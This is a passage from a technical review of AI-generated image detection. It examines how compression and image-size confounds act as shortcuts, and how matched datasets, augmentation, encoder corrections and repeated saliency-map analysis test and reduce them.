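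To keep content the same, Cozzolino and colleagues added noise to photographs by running a diffusion model partway backwards, then used the model to remove the noise. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but the detector's score rose as they ran the process further back. They then combined the coarse structure of each photograph with the fine detail of its copy, and vice versa. When the coarse structure came from the copy, the detector classified the image as generated even though the fine detail came from the photograph. The opposite combination moved its output towards "real". They used only pictures whose copies the detector had already tended to flag, and copies from a single generator. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) also finds that coarse structure is the cue that carries over between generators. Mild compression mostly removes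 fine detail, so a detector that relies on coarse structure gains little from an encoder's sensitivity to such compression.

*Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a result in the other direction. Its method looks for subtle differences in frequency and needs no training on labelled pictures. It worked substantially better with CLIP than with DINOv2 or DINOv3, plausibly because the DINO encoders learn to ignore small local changes. The DINOv3 encoder tested was small, which may have added to its disadvantage, but the DINOv2 encoder was large. Sensitivity to low-level traces may therefore help detectors that depend on fine detail and matter much less to those that use coarse structure.

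A direct test would measure compression sensitivity and detection accuracy in the same encoders, on real and generated pictures matched for format, size and compression history. If sensitivity explains detection, the encoders with the largest distraction gaps should still detect generated pictures best in the matched set.

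## Matching the data, retraining and repeating the explanation

A score shift shows that a detector responds to compression, but not how much of its accuracy came from compression. To measure that, a researcher can give both classes the same compression, retrain the same network and compare the two detectors. Retraining is meant to remove any shortcut based on compression, and the comparison also tests whether the original detector used one.

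If the original detector relied on the confound, it should score higher than the retrained one on test data with the old imbalance and lower on data without it. The retrained detector should score about the same on both. Clark and colleagues' watermark networks followed this pattern. If the original detector never relied on the confound, the two detectors should perform alike, except for differences caused by chance or by dropping pictures that had no match.

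Some detectors need no training, so a tester can equalise only their test files. When *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* did this, the detectors' response to compression changed but their rankings didn't, so the difference in format is unlikely to explain those rankings.

### Equal compression

Grommelt and colleagues retrained their GenImage detectors on photographs that were already JPEGs at quality 96, the most common setting in the dataset, and an equal number of generated pictures, which they saved at the same quality. Judging by the file headers, every training picture had been through JPEG compression only once. Saving everything again would have compressed the photographs twice.

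They compressed the test data by increasing amounts but didn't restrict it in this way. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all combinations of training and test generator.

| Quality of test pictures | Original training | Quality 96 only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91 | 67.17 | +13.26 |
| 80 | 50.62 | 59.37 | +8.75 |
| 60 | 50.58 | 55.07 | +4.49 |

The gain at quality 95 shows that generated pictures still contain usable evidence of their origin after this compression, so lost evidence can't fully explain why the original detectors missed so many of them. In the most extreme case, the BigGAN detector had labelled every picture at quality 95 as real, but after retraining it performed almost as well at quality 60 as at milder compression.

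Most of the other detectors still did badly at quality 60. Matching removes a bias, but it doesn't make a detector robust to compression that was absent from its training data or that destroys the evidence.

Removing the compression cue slightly raised accuracy on unfamiliar generators, which surprised Grommelt and colleagues. Every generator's pictures in GenImage are PNGs, so the cue should have helped a detector with all of them, and removing it should have lowered accuracy. They suggest that the retrained networks had to learn traces that also survive other processing. They also suggest that the original detectors had learned to tell real JPEG artefacts from diffusion models' imitations of them, and that this distinction carries over poorly to other generators.

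### Equal size

For the second constraint, they kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels in both width and height, and only the three generators that produce 512-pixel pictures. Each ImageNet category had as many photographs as generated pictures, all at quality 96. The program cropped every picture to 450 by 450 before shrinking it to 224, so all had the same amount of interpolation. These restrictions reduced the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

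The table gives average accuracy across GenImage's generators for ResNet50 and for Swin-T, a vision transformer.

| Training generator | ResNet50: original | ResNet50: matched | Swin-T: original | Swin-T: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16 | 83.90 | 74.14 | 85.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27 | 83.39 | 74.93 | 86.80 |
| Wukong | 71.61 | 80.93 | 73.20 | 84.80 |
| Average | 71.68 | 82.74 | 74.09 | 85.83 |

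Accuracy rose by more than 11 points with about a quarter of the data, although a smaller training set would normally lower it. It is unclear how much of the gain came from matching image sizes, because the new detectors' training data was also matched for compression and category, and the program prepared their test pictures differently, resizing each one to 512 pixels, cropping it to 450 and shrinking it to 224. Matching compression alone had improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators only slightly, so most of the gain probably came from the other changes.

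A drop in accuracy on one generator is better evidence about the effect of image size than the average gain. Accuracy rose by 41 points for one pair of training and test generators, but the Stable Diffusion detectors lost about 7 points on Wukong, whose images are also 512 pixels wide. In the original training, traces of shrinking from 512 pixels indicated that an image was generated. That cue helped the detectors with Wukong but could mislead them about generators with other image sizes. Removing it should therefore lower accuracy where the sizes match and raise it elsewhere.

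The smaller training set could also have lowered accuracy on Wukong, but it should then have lowered accuracy on the other generators too. Alternatively, Wukong and Stable Diffusion may share fine traces that compression at quality 96 weakens. The detectors from the first experiment could show whether size or compression was responsible, because their training images were matched for compression but not for size. If they were still about 7 points better on Wukong, size would be the likely cause.

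### Making the generated pictures from the photographs

Selecting matching files discards most of a dataset and leaves unmeasured differences. Researchers can instead make a generated copy of each photograph. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. The copies have the same subjects and dimensions as the originals, so the main remaining difference is the trace that the decoder leaves.

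They trained their detector with the same photographs and recipe as one that Riccardo Corvi and colleagues published in 2022. The generated pictures used to train Corvi's detector were made from captions and all measured 256 by 256 pixels. To compare the two detectors, they resized 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures from 512 pixels to between 128 and 1,024. After only a little shrinking, Corvi's detector labelled the generated pictures as real, and its scores for enlarged photographs moved towards "generated". The new detector's scores for photographs stayed much more stable, and it had trouble with generated pictures only after extreme shrinking.

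In a stricter version of the training, each batch contains both members of a pair, cropped identically. The table gives the percentage of pictures each detector classified correctly. "Processed" means random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes.

| | Generated from captions | Autoencoder copies | Copies paired in each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, processed | 98.4 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
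| Playground | 82.1 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Playground, processed | 24.3 | 61.3 | 76.4 |
| FLUX | 3.2 | 9.6 | 25.9 |

Playground's autoencoder is similar to the one used in training, while FLUX's is very different. Pairing helps a detector find the trace it learned, but doesn't help much with a generator that leaves a different kind.

The subject of the training pictures mattered little. Sundara Rajan and colleagues also trained detectors on 100,000 abstract pictures drawn by short graphics programs, paired with their autoencoder copies. These detectors identified between 96% and 100% of unprocessed pictures from six groups of generators, but recognised only about 84% of photographs as real.

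Guillaro's group, which built B-Free, used Stable Diffusion 2.1, including its diffusion steps, to regenerate each of 51,517 photographs. They then compared several ways of making the generated half of the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

| Generated training pictures | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from captions | 0.935 | 61.9% |
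| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Regenerated copies | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated copies, some with an object replaced | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, with more varied objects and further random alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Moving from captions to copies raised accuracy by 19 points but barely changed AUROC. The caption-based detector already ranked most generated pictures above photographs, but its scores were often on the wrong side of 0.5. A compression cue could cause this, because if neither class in a test set has been compressed, the cue shifts all the scores in the same direction without changing their ranking. The later gains came from adding variety rather than closer matching.

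The training set also affected accuracy when the network design stayed the same. RINE's balanced accuracy was 75.7% after training on an earlier latent diffusion dataset and 83.2% after training on B-Free's data. For a CLIP-based detector, it rose from 48.5% to 73.9%.

A copy matches its photograph only in the properties that the autoencoder reproduces. Some of Sundara Rajan and colleagues' photographs had been WebP files, and the copies may not have inherited the compression traces. The detector trained on these photographs and copies treated WebP compression as a sign of a photograph. Corvi's detector, which was trained on the same photographs, did too, so the autoencoder copies did not remove this confound. The detector trained on abstract pictures, which had never been WebP files, was much more robust to WebP compression.

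*Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a related problem, "artifact bias", in which the detector learns the trace of one reconstruction method instead of features common to generated pictures. To reduce this bias, the paper adds copies made by a different kind of network. Nebioglu and colleagues found that even detectors trained on aligned data, including B-Free, depend heavily on the trace that an autoencoder leaves across a whole edited picture. B-Free also remains somewhat sensitive to resizing and rotation.

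### Random alterations during training

Augmentation means altering the training pictures at random, for instance by compressing them, so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. It is easier than matching but may leave much of the imbalance in place. For example, if the photographs are JPEGs, the generated pictures are PNGs, and the program applies JPEG compression to half of each class, then every photograph has been JPEG-compressed but only half of the generated pictures have.

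| Times compressed | Photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 50% |
| Once | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 50% | 0% |

A detector that identified this compression history perfectly would still be right 75% of the time without using any evidence that an image was generated. Even if every picture were compressed, only the photographs would have been compressed twice.

Random resizing caused a similar problem for Corvi's detector. Its training program took a crop covering 8% to 100% of each picture and resized it to 256 by 256 pixels. The generated pictures were already that size, so their crops could only be enlarged. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, about 85% of roughly square crops would have to be shrunk. Resizing was meant to make the detector ignore changes in size, but this difference gave it a way to tell generated pictures from photographs.

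Ricker and colleagues trained a detector on images compressed at random JPEG qualities, and it worked well. Because the images in both classes were originally uncompressed, this result shows that augmentation can make a detector robust to compression, but not that it can correct a dataset whose classes differ in compression.

### Correcting an encoder

For encoders that recognise objects, Stojnić and colleagues tested both augmentation and a correction after training. The augmentation blurs pictures, changes their colours and turns some of them grey. The correction is a linear layer $f$ on top of the frozen encoder. A classifier $h$ first learns to predict each picture's compression setting from the layer's output. The layer then changes to minimise

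$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha L_{\text{keep}}+\beta L_{\text{separate}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\,\Big\|\,h(f(x))\right)$$

The first term keeps each embedding close to the original, and the second pushes apart embeddings of pictures with the same setting. The third is smallest when the classifier gives all $M$ settings equal probability. The two steps alternate ten times.

The table gives results for a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Guessing would give the probes 16.7% for compression and 33.3% for resizing.

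| | Probe: compression | Probe: resizing | Distraction gap: compression | Distraction gap: resizing | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 53.1% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 77.3% |
| Correction | 31.2% | 56.1% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 76.5% |

The correction used only compression settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing. A linear probe could undo any invertible linear layer, so the drop in probe accuracy must come from directions that the layer sets to zero, or shrinks so much that the probe fails to recover them in training. Directions that are only shrunk still carry the information, so the correction doesn't necessarily erase it.

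With augmentation, the network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet's categories rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to lower sensitivity to processing, but training on grey pictures could itself improve accuracy on sketches. The correction also helped many released encoders on unfamiliar kinds of picture, but it sometimes worsened the results of less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

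These remedies are better suited to a model that recognises dogs than to one that detects generated pictures. A detector may need the fine traces that blur and the correction suppress, so the remedies could lower the distraction gap while removing the evidence the detector is supposed to use.

### Computing the explanation again

To find out what a retrained detector relies on, the tester has to compute the explanation again with the same method and on the same pictures, because better accuracy alone doesn't show this. No study appears to have repeated the explanation for a detector retrained on pictures matched for compression or size. Grommelt and colleagues, for example, compare only performance. The most similar studies mostly concern visible shortcuts.

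*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks on pictures of horses and zebras, increasing the share of zebra pictures with a watermark from one network to the next. It then applied LRP to the same watermarked test pictures and summarised the maps by labelled segments, such as parts of the animal. Once 15% of the zebra pictures had the watermark, the summaries showed that it strongly influenced the network. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, so the watermark's influence was visible in the maps before accuracy changed much. Clark and colleagues' maps highlighted a watermark even in networks trained without one, so the increase in the watermark's relevance across networks is more informative than its level in any single network.

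*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) includes a shortcut closer to compression, in which the class predicts the kind of corruption applied to the whole image. Its example heatmaps highlight irrelevant areas for the ordinary network and the object for the corrected one. A network whose heatmap highlights the object could still be responding to the corruption of the object's own pixels, so these heatmaps don't establish that the correction worked.

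Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise smiles in portraits where smiling was associated with wearing a necktie. They then applied several corrections and used LRP and integrated gradients to measure the importance of a rectangle around the necktie.

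Changing only the decision threshold did not change the maps, which is a useful control because the network was the same. Further training against the association moved importance away from the necktie. Two methods that target the necktie's direction in the activations did too, but they also lowered accuracy.

Some of the measures need a baseline. One counts how many pixels in the rectangle became less important, and about half would do so by chance if the maps merely varied between training runs. Another, the average drop in importance inside the rectangle, would be positive if the new map were fainter everywhere. A network trained further on the same data without correction would show how much the maps change anyway.

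### How to read the result

The same baseline is necessary for a detector. A tester could train five detectors on the original data and five on the matched data, each from a different random start. For each picture, the tester correlates the maps of every pair of detectors and then computes

$$D=\bar r_{\text{same data}}-\bar r_{\text{different data}}$$

from the average correlations. If these are 0.80 and 0.55, changing the data altered the maps much more than a new random start did. If they are 0.57 and 0.55, it made almost no difference. There are 126 ways to split ten detectors into two groups of five, so the tester can check how many of them give a $D$ at least as large. All the maps should cover the same area of the picture, since matching may have changed the cropping.

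If the heatmaps move from plain backgrounds to eyes and hands, and accuracy on matched test data improves, it is likely that the original detector relied on the confound and that its maps partly reflected this. The new maps still need to be tested separately, for instance by editing the eyes and hands.

If the maps don't change after retraining, how to interpret them depends on whether the detector's behaviour changed. If accuracy and the score shift under compression are also unchanged, the original detector probably didn't rely on that confound, provided that the matching really removed it. If the score shift nearly disappears but both sets of maps highlight the face, the maps don't reflect the change in what the detector relies on. This is quite possible with compression, which leaves traces on the face too. In that case, the original map was not evidence that the detector relied on the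 face rather than on compression. The same reasoning applies to a vision-language model that still cites mismatched earrings after retraining has changed what its verdict depends on.

The maps may also change without any gain in accuracy on matched data. The retrained detector may have found a different shortcut, such as the difference in style between LAION and ImageNet, or it may have had too few training images. Stojnić and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing one bias amplified others, so the tester should repeat the audit and the score-shift tests after retraining. A fall in accuracy on the *original* test set doesn't show that retraining failed, since part of the earlier score may have come from the old shortcut.
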